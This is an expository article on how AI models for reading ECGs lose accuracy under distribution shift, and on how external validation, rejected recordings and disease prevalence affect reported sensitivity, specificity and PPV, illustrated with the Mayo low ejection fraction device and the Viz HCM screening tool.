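Let *x* be an ECG and *y* its diagnosis. A hospital's data follow a joint distribution, which one can write in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* ∣ *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* ∣ *y*).

A distribution shift is a change in any of these terms between training and use. Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTOOD*, define shifts in population, sensors, labels and time in this way. Labelling habits need an entry of their own:

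| What differs | Term that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Age, severity and other illnesses | Inputs, P(*x*) | Mean age is 50 in the Shandong source and 63 in CPSC |
| How common each diagnosis is | Labels, P(*y*) | Sinus bradycardia, a slow but otherwise ordinary rhythm, makes up 38% of the Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo ECGs and 3% of PTB and PTB-XL |
| Machines, filters and leads | Inputs for a given diagnosis, P(*x* ∣ *y*) | Some machines take 500 measurements a second and others 1,000 |
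| Labelling habits | The relation between input and label, P(*y* ∣ *x*) | One hospital's "flutter" is another's "fibrillation" |
| Period | Any of these, over time | A hospital replaces its machines or adopts new diagnostic criteria |

If only a diagnosis's prevalence, P(*y*), changes, a tool keeps its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC for that diagnosis, but its PPV and calibration change. A change in equipment can worsen all of these measures. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) reports tests of eight models on lead II alone, as a small portable device might record it. On the full set of PTB-XL diagnoses, three of the models had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than chance.

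A model cannot overcome differences in labelling by reading ECGs more accurately. In four of Leinonen and colleagues' sources, atrial fibrillation outnumbers atrial flutter, a related but more regular rhythm, by between 3 and 25 to 1, but in Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo, flutter outnumbers fibrillation by more than 4 to 1. Patients are unlikely to differ that much, so the labellers probably used different criteria to separate the two rhythms. A model that learned one set of criteria will be marked wrong on some ECGs labelled under the other, even if it reads every tracing consistently. The Shandong hospital also did not record sinus rhythm as a separate finding on abnormal ECGs, so the researchers filled it in with a statistical model trained on the other sources.

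To test how distinct the sources were, Leinonen and colleagues trained a ResNet to identify where an ECG came from. Given the tracing, age and sex, it was right 96.9% of the time. Always choosing the largest source would have been right 42.4% of the time, and a model given only the diagnoses reached 62.5%. Most of the clues to the source therefore came from something other than the diagnoses. Some may have come from the researchers' processing, because they padded short recordings with zeros to about 16 seconds, which left the original length detectable.

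### A network that recognised the operating theatre

Differences of this kind become dangerous when they coincide with the diagnosis. Brisk, Bond and colleagues (2019), at Ulster University and Craigavon Hospital in Northern Ireland, discovered this in their own work. In *Augmenting expert detection of early coronary artery occlusion from 12 lead electrocardiograms*, they set out to detect a blocked coronary artery within about a minute, using a public database from the 1990s of patients in whom doctors had deliberately blocked an artery for several minutes by inflating a small balloon during treatment.

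The researchers took two ten-second ECGs from each of 76 patients, one from before the procedure and one recorded a minute into the balloon inflation. They used 5-fold cross-validation and tested every version of the network on held-out patients. Their main measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV).

The network detected 66 of the 76 blockages and raised 20 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 87%, a PPV of 77% and an F1 of 0.814. It outperformed three experienced cardiologists on the same ECGs, and the paper called the result "super human".

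The group later noticed a flaw in the comparison. Staff had recorded the ECGs with a blockage in the operating theatre and those without one in a room outside it. In *Artificial intelligence for automated ECG analysis*, an editorial on the study, de Jaegere (2021) identifies background electrical activity from theatre equipment, such as the X-ray system, as the likely cue. The group repeated the experiment in *The effect of confounding data features on a deep learning algorithm* (2021), using comparison ECGs recorded in the theatre before the balloon was inflated. The F1 score fell to 0.533. With equal numbers of ECGs in the two groups, flipping a coin gives about 0.5, and flagging every ECG gives 0.667.

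Despite the second result, a blocked artery can leave signs on the ECG. Using the standard criteria for a heart attack, the cardiologists identified 39 of the 76 blockages with only four false alarms. The 2021 paper concludes that the dataset was too small for the network to learn the real signs. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* describes a later, more accurate model, developed and validated with 540,372 emergency ECGs. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Its accuracy was similar when measured separately for different kinds of ECG hardware, which is a useful check because a model cannot use the make of the machine to rank patients who were all recorded on the same kind.

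Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the flaw because, in the original data, staff recorded ECGs in the theatre for every patient with the diagnosis and for no patient without it. A model that detected only the theatre would have had a sensitivity and specificity of 100% in both training and held-out patients. More patients or more folds would have made the result look more certain without making it more valid.

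A weaker link between recording device and diagnosis can still inflate a result. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one site in PTB-XL, 82% of ECGs from one device were normal, compared with 29% from another. Suppose each device had recorded 1,000 patients, and a model flagged everyone recorded on the second. It would flag 710 of the 890 patients with an abnormal ECG, a sensitivity of 80%, and leave 820 of the 1,110 patients with a normal ECG unflagged, a specificity of 74%. Its AUROC would be 0.77 on held-out patients from this site, even though it used no information about the heart. At a hospital that used only one of the devices, its AUROC would be 0.5.

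Testing at an outside hospital reveals such a cue only if the cue and the disease are linked differently there. If every hospital recorded its sickest patients at the bedside with a portable machine, leave-source-out cross-validation would not reveal that a model had learned to recognise portable machines. In that case, researchers have to remove the link themselves, as the Ulster group did with new comparison ECGs.

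Mussabayeva and colleagues took two pretrained ECG networks, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, and trained two classifiers on the features of each. They trained one on the original data and the other on data weighted to remove the link between device and diagnosis. They then tested both on the same held-out ECGs, first with weights that preserved the original link and then with weights that reversed it. Reversing the link lowered AUROC more for the classifier trained on unweighted data. The extra loss was 0.023 for ECGFounder and 0.060 for CLEF-Small. For another pair of devices with almost no link to diagnosis, there was practically no extra loss.

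The device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's features than from CLEF-Small's, even though ECGFounder's classifier depended on it less. A model's ability to tell sources apart, like the 96.9% in Leinonen and colleagues' experiment, is therefore a reason to look for shortcuts but not evidence that a diagnostic model uses them. A classifier given only age, sex and year of recording had an extra loss of 0.061, so much of the device cue came from who was recorded on each device and when, rather than from the hardware.

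Removing the device cue can also remove useful information. Mussabayeva and colleagues deleted the direction in each network's features that best separated the devices. For ECGFounder, this eliminated 91% of the extra loss and lowered ordinary AUROC by only 0.004. For CLEF-Small, it eliminated 63% of the extra loss but lowered ordinary AUROC by 0.039, a larger drop than they had decided in advance to accept.

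### When the loss is small

Many models do perform well on data from other hospitals, especially when the diagnosis is visible on the tracing. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that two networks trained on PTB-XL to detect atrial fibrillation had AUROCs of at least 0.93 on three outside databases. A shared labelling scheme also helps. *S2M2ECG* (2025) found little loss in performance when training on either the Chapman-Shaoxing or the Ningbo database and testing on the other. These databases use the same categories, and Leinonen and colleagues had merged them into one source.

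Models trained on few patients are more likely to fail on data from a new source. When Li and colleagues trained heartbeat classifiers on one database and tested them on others, the results depended heavily on the training database. With the two most useful training databases, a classifier that used hand-specified features averaged a micro-F1 of 0.811 on other databases, compared with 0.459 for a ResNet that learned from the raw signal. But in Leinonen and colleagues' much larger collection, both neural networks beat the simpler models at every unseen source.

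For hidden disease, two studies from 2026 give internal and external results side by side. Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, trained a model on 10,142 patients from seven US sites to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, and tested it at three other sites. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision*, trained a model for 13 conditions at a Beijing hospital, using one lead. They tested it on other patients there, on patients from a separate period, and on 16,621 ECGs from a hospital in Tianjin. Some of the AUROCs were:

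| Model and condition | Training sites | Same hospital, separate period | Other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-site model: low ejection fraction | 0.880 | – | 0.878 |
| Single-lead model: mitral stenosis (a narrowed valve) | 0.836 | 0.889 | 0.906 |
| Single-lead model: mitral regurgitation (a leaking valve) | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.806 |
| Single-lead model: weak left ventricle | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.866 |
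| Single-lead model: enlarged right atrium | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.803 |
| Single-lead model: enlarged left ventricle | 0.868 | 0.838 | 0.698 |
| Single-lead model: aortic regurgitation (a leaking valve) | 0.928 | 0.807 | 0.639 |

The middle column shows temporal validation, which means testing a model on patients from a later period than its training data. This can reveal that a model depends on old equipment or diagnostic habits, but the hospital and most of its practices stay the same, so good results are poor evidence that the model will work elsewhere. Across all 13 conditions, the median loss was 0.008 in the separate period and 0.058 in Tianjin. *Development and validation of deep learning ECG-based prediction of myocardial infarction*, a study of emergency patients in the Stockholm region, also found similar accuracy in a random test set and a later one.

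Some of the changes in the table are uncertain because the conditions are rare. The gain for mitral stenosis could easily be chance, because the 95% interval for the Beijing result runs from 0.685 to 0.971. The loss for aortic regurgitation is too large to be chance, with intervals of 0.841 to 0.979 in Beijing and 0.609 to 0.669 in Tianjin. He and colleagues took their labels from doctors' written reports on echocardiograms, so part of the loss may come from differences in which valve leaks doctors at each hospital mentioned.

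Ejection fraction is a measured number, so it is less open to such differences. The ten-site model's test was also easier because each of its three new sites belonged to a health system that had supplied training patients, and the prevalence of low ejection fraction was almost identical in the internal (8.71%) and external (8.72%) tests. The result is good evidence that the model works at other sites in those systems, but weaker evidence that it would work at a hospital with different machines and referral practices.

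Sensitivity and specificity were also similar at the new sites (81.2% and 81.0%) and internally (82.9% and 80.4%). Calibration needed correcting, because the developers had deliberately overrepresented patients with the disease in training and the model's average predicted risk was 28.4%, more than three times the true prevalence. They fitted a correction on the internal patients, and it worked at the new sites too, lowering the average to 8.6%.

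Performance varied widely among the three new sites, which the combined figure does not show. AUROC was 0.917 at the Sharp HealthCare site, 0.873 at Sanford Health and 0.836 at Texas Health Resources. Specificity was 89.3% in patients under 60 but 72.3% in those over 75, so a hospital with older patients should expect more false alarms even if its equipment and labels match the training data. DAIC's *Study Shows AI-Powered ECG Could Help Patients Requiring Lifelong Heart Monitoring* (2026) reports that accuracy also varied among five outside hospitals testing a tool that detects harmful changes in the heart after surgery for a congenital defect. The researchers advise each hospital to check the tool on its own patients before using it.

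## The low ejection fraction device: a strong retrospective study and its limits

An older tool for low ejection fraction, developed at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, underwent a harder test than the ten-site model. Researchers ran the finished product, without further adjustment, on records from four health systems that were not involved in its training.

### From Mayo's archive to a finished device

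Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a convolutional network on paired ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 Mayo patients. They tested it on another 52,870, about 8% of whom had an ejection fraction of 35% or lower. The AUROC was 0.93, the sensitivity 86.3% and the specificity 85.7%. Among patients with an ejection fraction above the cutoff, those the network flagged were about four times as likely to develop a weak ventricle later, so some of the false positives may have been early warnings.

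The 52,870 were held-out Mayo patients, so this was an internal test. Mayo Clinic (2019), in an article about the work, nevertheless described them as "reserved for external validation".

The network did much worse on a random sample of the general population in two Russian cities. In *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) tested it on 4,277 adults, of whom only 26 had an ejection fraction of 35% or lower. The AUROC was 0.82, and at Mayo's threshold the network detected seven of the 26, a sensitivity of 26.9% (95% interval 11.6% to 47.8%). A much lower threshold would have detected 22, but it would also have flagged 36% of all participants, and the team chose it using the same 26 cases.

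The researchers suggest several reasons for the drop. People in a random sample probably have milder disease than hospital patients, and the Russian ECG machines filtered the signal differently. The reference standard was also unreliable, because two ways of calculating ejection fraction from the same scans agreed poorly. There were too few cases (26) to tell how much each of these mattered.

Mayo licensed the algorithm to a company called Anumana. The developers rebuilt the network in different software, raised the cutoff to an ejection fraction of 40% to match heart failure guidelines, and added checks that reject unsuitable recordings. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such software, cleared the device and published a summary of how it was trained (FDA, 2023). The developers used data from 93,722 Mayo patients, with half for training, 20% for tuning and 30% for testing.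 On the test patients, sensitivity was 85.7% and specificity was 84.2%.

The device shows the doctor one of three results: low ejection fraction detected, not detected, or error. The network computes a score, but US rules currently limit such devices to reporting a category.

### Four outside health systems and a fixed threshold

In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested the device on patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Montefiore Medical Center in New York, Monument Health in South Dakota and the University of Utah. Regulators had required sites separate from Mayo. The researchers chose sites that differed in geography and population, could export digital ECGs, and had sound written procedures for measuring ejection fraction. These criteria excluded hospitals with weaker record systems or looser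 echocardiography practice.

Each site worked backwards from the date it joined until it had 4,000 adults with an echocardiogram and an ECG from the 30 days before it. For each person, the site used the latest echocardiogram and the most recent ECG before it that did not show a pacemaker rhythm, because the device cannot handle those rhythms. The median gap between the two tests was one day among the patients analysed. Taking patients in date order gave the sites little opportunity to pick easy cases and preserved the real prevalence of low ejection fraction among patients who have both tests. Because each person contributed only one record, the ordinary formulas for confidence intervals were also valid.

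The team accepted only ejection fractions measured with Simpson's biplane method as the reference standard, and excluded estimates by eye. In this method, an examiner traces the ventricle's outline in two views and software computes its volume as a stack of discs. Nobody re-read the scans, so any errors in the hospitals' original reports remained in the study's data. Barboza and colleagues rated the reference standard "unclear" for this reason, but rated the study's overall risk of bias as low.

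The developers had set the device's threshold before the study, and Carter and colleagues did not adjust the device to the new data. They also decided in advance that the device would pass only if the lower limits of the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity both exceeded 80%. This is stricter than requiring measured values above 80%. A device with a true sensitivity of 80% would have a measured sensitivity above 80% about half the time by luck, but it would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing this test.

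The 80% threshold is a convention. A device that passes may still miss nearly one case in five, and whether that is acceptable depends on what would have happened to those patients without the device.

Anumana paid for the study through a contract with Mayo. Mayo coordinated the study and alone had access to the data. Anumana took no part in the analysis, but it drafted the report for the FDA jointly with Mayo. The study was still not independent, because Mayo and several of its researchers stand to earn money from the algorithm, and four of the paper's 19 authors work for Anumana. These interests make the locked threshold and the criterion set in advance more important, since they left the investigators few choices that could have favoured the device.

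Outsiders can rarely run such a test. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* that a team trying to compare published models for this condition could test only four of 51.

### Why the study needed 16,000 records

Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, so the team first worked out how many of them it needed. It assumed a true sensitivity of 85% and wanted a 90% chance of showing that the value exceeded 80%. The usual approximation for comparing a proportion with a fixed value is

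*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 1.28 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.80)]² ≈ 617.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 1.28 from the 90% chance of success. The denominator is the margin between the expected and required sensitivity. Because the formula squares this margin, halving it would roughly quadruple the number of cases. Carter and colleagues used an exact calculation and also got 617.

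They did not know how common low ejection fraction would be at the sites. At a prevalence of 10% they would need 6,170 patients to find 617 cases, and at 5% they would need 12,340. They chose 16,000 to allow for unusable ECGs, so even at 5% the study could lose almost 23% of its records and still have enough cases.

The study ended up with 1,096 cases. With that many, the device had to flag about 904 (82.5%) to pass, and it flagged 926. Specificity was easier to estimate than sensitivity because more than 12,000 patients did not have the disease.

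### Results at the new sites

The device returned a result for 13,960 patients, and 7.9% of them had a low ejection fraction. Barboza and colleagues reconstructed the counts:

| | Ejection fraction 40% or lower | Ejection fraction above 40% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 926 | 2,115 | 3,041 |
| **Not flagged** | 170 | 10,749 | 10,919 |
| **Total** | 1,096 | 12,864 | 13,960 |

These counts give the following results, with 95% intervals from Carter and colleagues:

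- Sensitivity was 84.5% (82.2% to 86.6%).
- Specificity was 83.6% (82.9% to 84.2%).
- PPV was 30.5% (28.8% to 32.1%).
- NPV was 98.4% (98.2% to 98.7%).

The AUROC was 0.92. Both lower limits cleared 80%, so the device passed.

Sensitivity at the four sites was only 1.2 percentage points lower than in Mayo's own test patients, and specificity only 0.6 points lower, even though the patients differed considerably. Mayo's test group was 91% white and 1.4% Black, compared with 66% and 10% at the four sites. These small drops are strong evidence that the device does not depend on quirks of Mayo's machines or records. Sensitivity and specificity also exceeded 80% at each site, but Montefiore had only 151 cases, so the sensitivity estimate there could easily be off by six points in either direction.

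**Severity.** The device was much better at finding very weak hearts than moderately weak ones. Carter and colleagues give the share flagged at the two extremes, and subtraction from the totals gives the rest:

| Ejection fraction | Patients | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or lower | 545 | 503 | 92% |
| Above 30%, up to 40% | 551 | 423 | 77% |
| Above 40%, below 50% | 924 | 477 | 52% |
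| 50% or higher | 11,940 | 1,638 | 14% |

Almost a quarter of the false positives had an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%, which is below normal, so a scan would still have been useful for many of them. Small measurement errors may also have put some patients close to 40% on the wrong side of the cutoff. The same table shows how sensitivity depends on the mix of patients. A clinic whose cases were mostly in the second row would see lower sensitivity than the headline figure, even if the device worked as it did in the study.

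The team compared age groups using the diagnostic odds ratio, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN), which is higher when a test better separates sick from healthy people. The ratio was 27.7 overall, 43.4 for patients in their fifties, 25.8 for those under 40 and 16.3 for those aged 80 or more. The device missed more cases in young patients and raised more false alarms in the oldest.

The odds ratio was lower in people with a history of heart failure or a heart attack. The device flagged more of them, so its sensitivity was higher but its specificity was lower. According to the FDA's summary, the device performed worst in underweight patients. Results did not differ significantly by sex, race, abnormal electrical conduction or make of ECG machine. However, only one site used Philips machines and the other three used General Electric ones, so the comparison of makes was also a comparison of one hospital with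 three others.

Pregnant and postpartum women are a harder test of the device's weakness in young people. The FDA cleared the device for adults at risk of heart failure, explicitly including postpartum women. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested a later cleared version on 1,820 pregnant or postpartum women (median age 31) in four countries. That version's AUROC was 0.865, but its sensitivity was only 46.1%.

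A newer version, also trained on Mayo patients' data, learned from 2.88 million ECGs, including many more from young women. It raised the AUROC to 0.925, slightly higher than in Carter and colleagues' study, but its sensitivity was 64.1%, about 20 points lower than in that study. It ranked the women well, but many with a weak heart still scored below a threshold that its developers had chosen for a much older population.

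### Recordings the device could not use

The results so far leave out 2,040 of the 16,000 patients, or about one in eight, because the device rejected their ECGs. In 1,719 of these cases, the main problem was that the ECG machine's low-pass filter was on a setting the device could not accept. This filter removes rapid changes in voltage, such as those from tense muscles.

Each site supplied exactly 4,000 records, so the number of usable ones shows how many each site lost:

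| Site | Unusable records | Share of site's records | Low ejection fraction among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 32 | 0.8% | 9.7% |
| Monument Health | 127 | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| University of Utah | 598 | 15.0% | 7.1% |
| Montefiore | 1,283 | 32.1% | 5.6% |

None of these hospitals had a rejection rate close to the average of one in eight. At a buyer's hospital, the device could read nearly every ECG or reject a third of them. Montefiore also had the highest proportions of Black and Hispanic patients, so the rejected ECGs were not spread evenly across racial and ethnic groups. The finding that accuracy did not vary by race applies only to people whose ECGs the device could read.

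Rejecting a doubtful recording is safer than guessing, but it leaves the patient without a result. Carter and colleagues therefore added an intention-to-diagnose analysis, which includes every patient the researchers meant to test. They counted each unusable ECG as a missed case if the patient had a low ejection fraction and as a false alarm if not. Sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were 78.9% and 73.4%, so by this count the device would have failed both criteria.

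The count is deliberately harsh, since no clinic would treat the same error message as reassuring in sick patients and alarming in healthy ones. The published percentages imply that about 114 of the 2,040 patients had a low ejection fraction, which is enough to work out what happens under more realistic policies:

| Treatment of unusable ECGs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 84.5% | 83.6% |
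| Count each as a mistake | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| Treat the patients as not flagged | 76.5% | 85.7% |
| Send the patients for a scan | 86.0% | 72.7% |

A clinic that ignored the error messages would miss nearly one in four cases. If it sent every patient with an error message for a scan, it would scan 32% of everyone tested. Changing the filter setting and repeating the ECG is probably the cheapest remedy, but the study did not try this. The FDA (2025) has since cleared the device for two more Philips models based on software and labelling checks, without a new study in patients.

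### Whether a negative result can defer a scan

The device gave 78% of the patients a negative result, and Carter and colleagues suggest that doctors could use such a result to defer an echocardiogram "when other clinical findings are absent". Their main support is the NPV of 98.4%. But 92.1% of all the patients did not have a low ejection fraction, so the NPV needs to be compared with that figure. A negative result lowered a patient's chance of having a low ejection fraction from 7.9% to 1.6%, about a fifth of what it had been.

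That is a real reduction, and a comparison with the other groups shows why the NPV alone cannot reveal it:

| Group tested | No low ejection fraction, before any test | NPV | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US health systems | 92.1% | 98.4% | 170 of 1,096 (16%) |
| Pregnant and postpartum women, cleared version | 92.7% | 95.8% | about 69 of 128 (54%) |
| Russian adults, 2019 network, cutoff 35% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 19 of 26 (73%) |

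All three NPVs look reassuring. In Russia the network had the highest NPV and missed almost three-quarters of the cases.

If doctors at the four US sites had cancelled the echocardiogram for every patient the device did not flag, they would have avoided 10,919 scans and missed 170 people with a low ejection fraction, or one for every 64 scans avoided. Forty-two of the 170 had an ejection fraction of 30% or lower. Echocardiograms can also reveal leaking valves, thickened muscle and other problems that this device was not built to detect, and the study did not count how many of these doctors would have missed by cancelling the scans.

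The evidence is also a problem for the proposal, since patients in the study had already had an echocardiogram in ordinary care, usually because a doctor saw a reason for one. The FDA's clearance states that a negative result should not rule out further testing in patients at high risk. Anumana's *Instructions for Use ECG Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT)* (2023), written for an earlier version that the company offered during the COVID-19 pandemic, went further and told doctors not to use the tool in place of an echocardiogram that a patient needed. But people with no symptoms or risk factors usually have no planned scan to defer.

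The figures better support using the device to decide which patients get an echocardiogram first. Flagged patients were about 19 times as likely as unflagged patients to have a low ejection fraction (30.5% against 1.6%). A hospital with a long wait for echocardiograms could scan flagged patients early without cancelling anyone's appointment.

### Known heart failure and unseen results

The device is meant to find weak hearts that nobody knows about, but 24.3% of the patients in the study had a recorded history of heart failure. Carter and colleagues report that more than 17% of this group had a low ejection fraction. That makes at least 577 people, more than half of the cases in the study. Some may have received the diagnosis because of the scan that the study used, but many probably had doctors who already knew about the problem.

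Fewer than 5% of the remaining 10,569 patients had a low ejection fraction. Sensitivity in this group must have been below the overall 84.5%, because it was above that in people with known heart failure. The overall figure is therefore probably somewhat too high for the undiagnosed patients the device is meant to find. A separate analysis of people without known heart failure, with its own confidence interval, would be more useful to a primary care clinic than the combined result.

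The study also includes only people whom doctors had sent for an echocardiogram, a source of bias that the developers of a later tool, EchoNext, had to address. The small Russian test included people without such referrals, but it used an older version of the device with a different cutoff, so it doesn't show how many cases the current device would miss in the general population.

Finally, no doctor saw the device's output, so the study could not show whether its flags would change patients' care. The EAGLE trial tested that with an earlier version of the device.

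## Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy: what a flag means when the disease is rare

At the four health systems that tested Mayo's device, about one patient in 13 had a low ejection fraction, as did 30% of the patients the device flagged. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is much rarer, so a tool that screens for it can raise a false alarm in fewer than one in 100 people without the disease and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

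### The disease and the device

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) is a thickening of the heart muscle that is often inherited. Doctors diagnose it when the wall of the left ventricle measures at least 15 mm on a scan and no other condition explains the thickness. For someone with an affected relative or a known mutation, 13 mm is enough. Many patients have no symptoms for years, but the thick muscle can obstruct blood flow. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* describes HCM as the most common cause of sudden cardiac death in young athletes. After diagnosis, doctors can offer drugs, surgery or an implanted defibrillator, and test the patient's relatives.

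Most people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) do not know they have it. Lewontin, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy with AI-ECG*, estimate that between 1 in 500 and 1 in 200 people have HCM, but only about 1 in 3,000 have been diagnosed. More than 90% of patients have an abnormal ECG, but the same abnormalities can have other causes. Siontis, Wieczorek and colleagues, in *Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy detection with artificial intelligence electrocardiography in international cohorts*, list several, including high blood pressure, a narrowed aortic valve and athletic training.

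Viz HCM, made by the San Francisco company Viz.ai, analyses 12-lead ECGs from routine care and notifies a doctor of possible HCM through a phone app. The doctor looks at the patient's records and decides whether to order a scan. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, which explains why the agency allowed the device onto the US market, describes a training collection of 831,329 ECGs from 301,106 patients in the United States, Israel, Germany and Brazil. The developers split the collection by patient.

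### The test at three Massachusetts hospitals

The main test of the device was a retrospective case–control study. It used ECGs from 291 patients with HCM and 2,905 without, recorded between 2017 and 2022 at two Boston hospitals and one in nearby Salem:

| Hospital | Flagged among patients with HCM | Sensitivity | Flagged among patients without HCM | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's | 82 of 111 | 73.9% | 11 of 968 | 98.9% |
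| Massachusetts General | 75 of 107 | 70.1% | 4 of 978 | 99.6% |
| Salem | 42 of 73 | 57.5% | 10 of 959 | 99.0% |
| All three | 199 of 291 | 68.4% | 25 of 2,905 | 99.1% |

The 95% interval for Salem runs from 46.1% to 68.2% and overlaps those of the Boston hospitals, so chance may explain part of the gap. The device also found a smaller share of the women with HCM (61.2%) than of the men (75.0%).

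The reference standard was stronger for patients with HCM than for those without. Candidates for both groups came from diagnosis codes, and one cardiologist then reviewed each patient's chart and any available scans. A second cardiologist checked only 60 of the 3,196 cases. Patients without a scan counted as free of HCM if their charts did not mention it, which is weak evidence of its absence because most people with HCM do not know they have it. At the population rates that Lewontin and colleagues cite, 5 to 14 of the 2,905 patients counted as free of HCM would have had it undiagnosed. If the device flagged two-thirds of them, three to nine of the 25 alarms counted as false would have been correct.

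A second weakness could have made the device look better than it is. The FDA reports that the cardiologists confirmed HCM using the Cornell or Sokolow-Lyon criteria. Lin and colleagues explain that both criteria use ECG voltages to recognise a thickened left ventricle. To the extent that these criteria decided who had the disease, the test was circular, because it judged an ECG-based device against a diagnosis also based on the ECG.

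### From 89% to 14%

In the test, 199 of the 224 flags were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 89%. But HCM patients made up 9.1% of the test group only because the study selected them separately. For a population in which 0.2% have the disease, the FDA gives a PPV of 13.7%, and Bayes' rule relates the two figures through the disease's prevalence.

Write *D* for having the disease, + for a flag, and π for prevalence. The rule is

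PPV = P(*D* ∣ +) = P(+ ∣ *D*) P(*D*) / P(+).

P(+ ∣ *D*) is the sensitivity and P(*D*) is π. A flag can come from someone with the disease or someone without it, so P(+) is the sum of the two possibilities:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

With 199/291 as the sensitivity, 25/2,905 as the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) and π = 0.002, the result is

(0.6838 × 0.002) / (0.6838 × 0.002 + 0.00861 × 0.998) = 0.137.

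The rounded specificity of 99.1% would give 13.2% instead. At low prevalence, even a rounding error in specificity changes the answer. For 100,000 people, the formula implies these counts:

| | HCM | No HCM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 137 | 859 | 996 |
| **Not flagged** | 63 | 98,941 | 99,004 |
| **Total** | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

There are about six false alarms for each correct flag. The device is as accurate as it was in the test, but there are now 499 people without the disease for every person with it, compared with ten in the test.

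The same calculation is easier to do with odds, the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is about 79 for this test. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of HCM by 79, whatever the prevalence. The PPV is 13.7% at a prevalence of 0.2% and 28.5% at 0.5%, the upper end of the range that Lewontin and colleagues give. Half of flagged patients would have HCM at a prevalence of about 1.2%. The 95% interval that the FDA reports for its PPV, 10.1% to 19.9%, assumes a prevalence of exactly 0.2%, so it leaves out uncertainty about prevalence, which is the largest source of uncertainty in the PPV.

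When a disease is this rare, a better PPV has to come mainly from higher specificity. If the device found every case, the PPV would rise only to 19%, because the 859 false alarms would remain. If specificity instead dropped to 98%, the PPV would fall to 6%.

A Mayo Clinic model for the same disease uses a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity more evenly. Siontis and colleagues tested it on 773 patients with HCM and 3,867 without, in Switzerland, Britain and South Korea, and found a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 87.7%. In 100,000 people with a prevalence of 0.2%, a model with that accuracy would find about 29 more cases than Viz HCM but raise over 11,000 more false alarms, and its PPV would be 1.3%. The two models were tested on different groups, so the comparison can't establish which is better, but it shows why a tool for mass screening needs a high threshold.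 Siontis and colleagues recommend raising theirs for screening.

### The same problem with low ejection fraction

The pattern is not peculiar to HCM. Lin and colleagues contrast PPVs of 4.9% to 6.9% in outpatients, from prospective studies of tools for low ejection fraction, with 32.0% to 83.3% in groups with more disease. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the prevalence behind each PPV:

| Patients | Ejection fraction cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Implied prevalence |
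|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients without known heart failure, at the developers' hospital | 35% or lower | 92.6% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Patients with an echocardiogram within a year of the ECG | 35% or lower | 82.5% | 86.8% | 32.0% | 7.0% |
| Pregnant and postpartum women | Below 45% | 100% | 98.9% | 83.3% | 5.0% |

The tool in the outpatient study had higher sensitivity and specificity than the one in the second row, but its PPV was only about a fifth as high because the disease was less prevalent. Prevalence does not explain the 83.3% PPV in the study of pregnant and postpartum women, since fewer of them had the disease than of the patients in the row above. That study had only 100 participants, and its percentages imply five cases and one false alarm, so the PPV is based on only six flags, five of them correct. The studies also used different cutoffs. The range of PPVs therefore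 overstates how much prevalence alone can change PPV.

### When the recalculation breaks down

The calculation for HCM changed one number, the prevalence, and kept sensitivity and specificity fixed. That is valid if patients with the disease resemble those in the test, and so do patients without it. As the low ejection fraction device showed, sensitivity depends on the mix of patients, because it is an average:

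sensitivity = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …,

where *w*₁ is the share of patients with the first form or stage of the disease and *s*₁ is the share of them whom the tool flags. Researchers call a change in sensitivity that comes from different values of *w* a spectrum effect.

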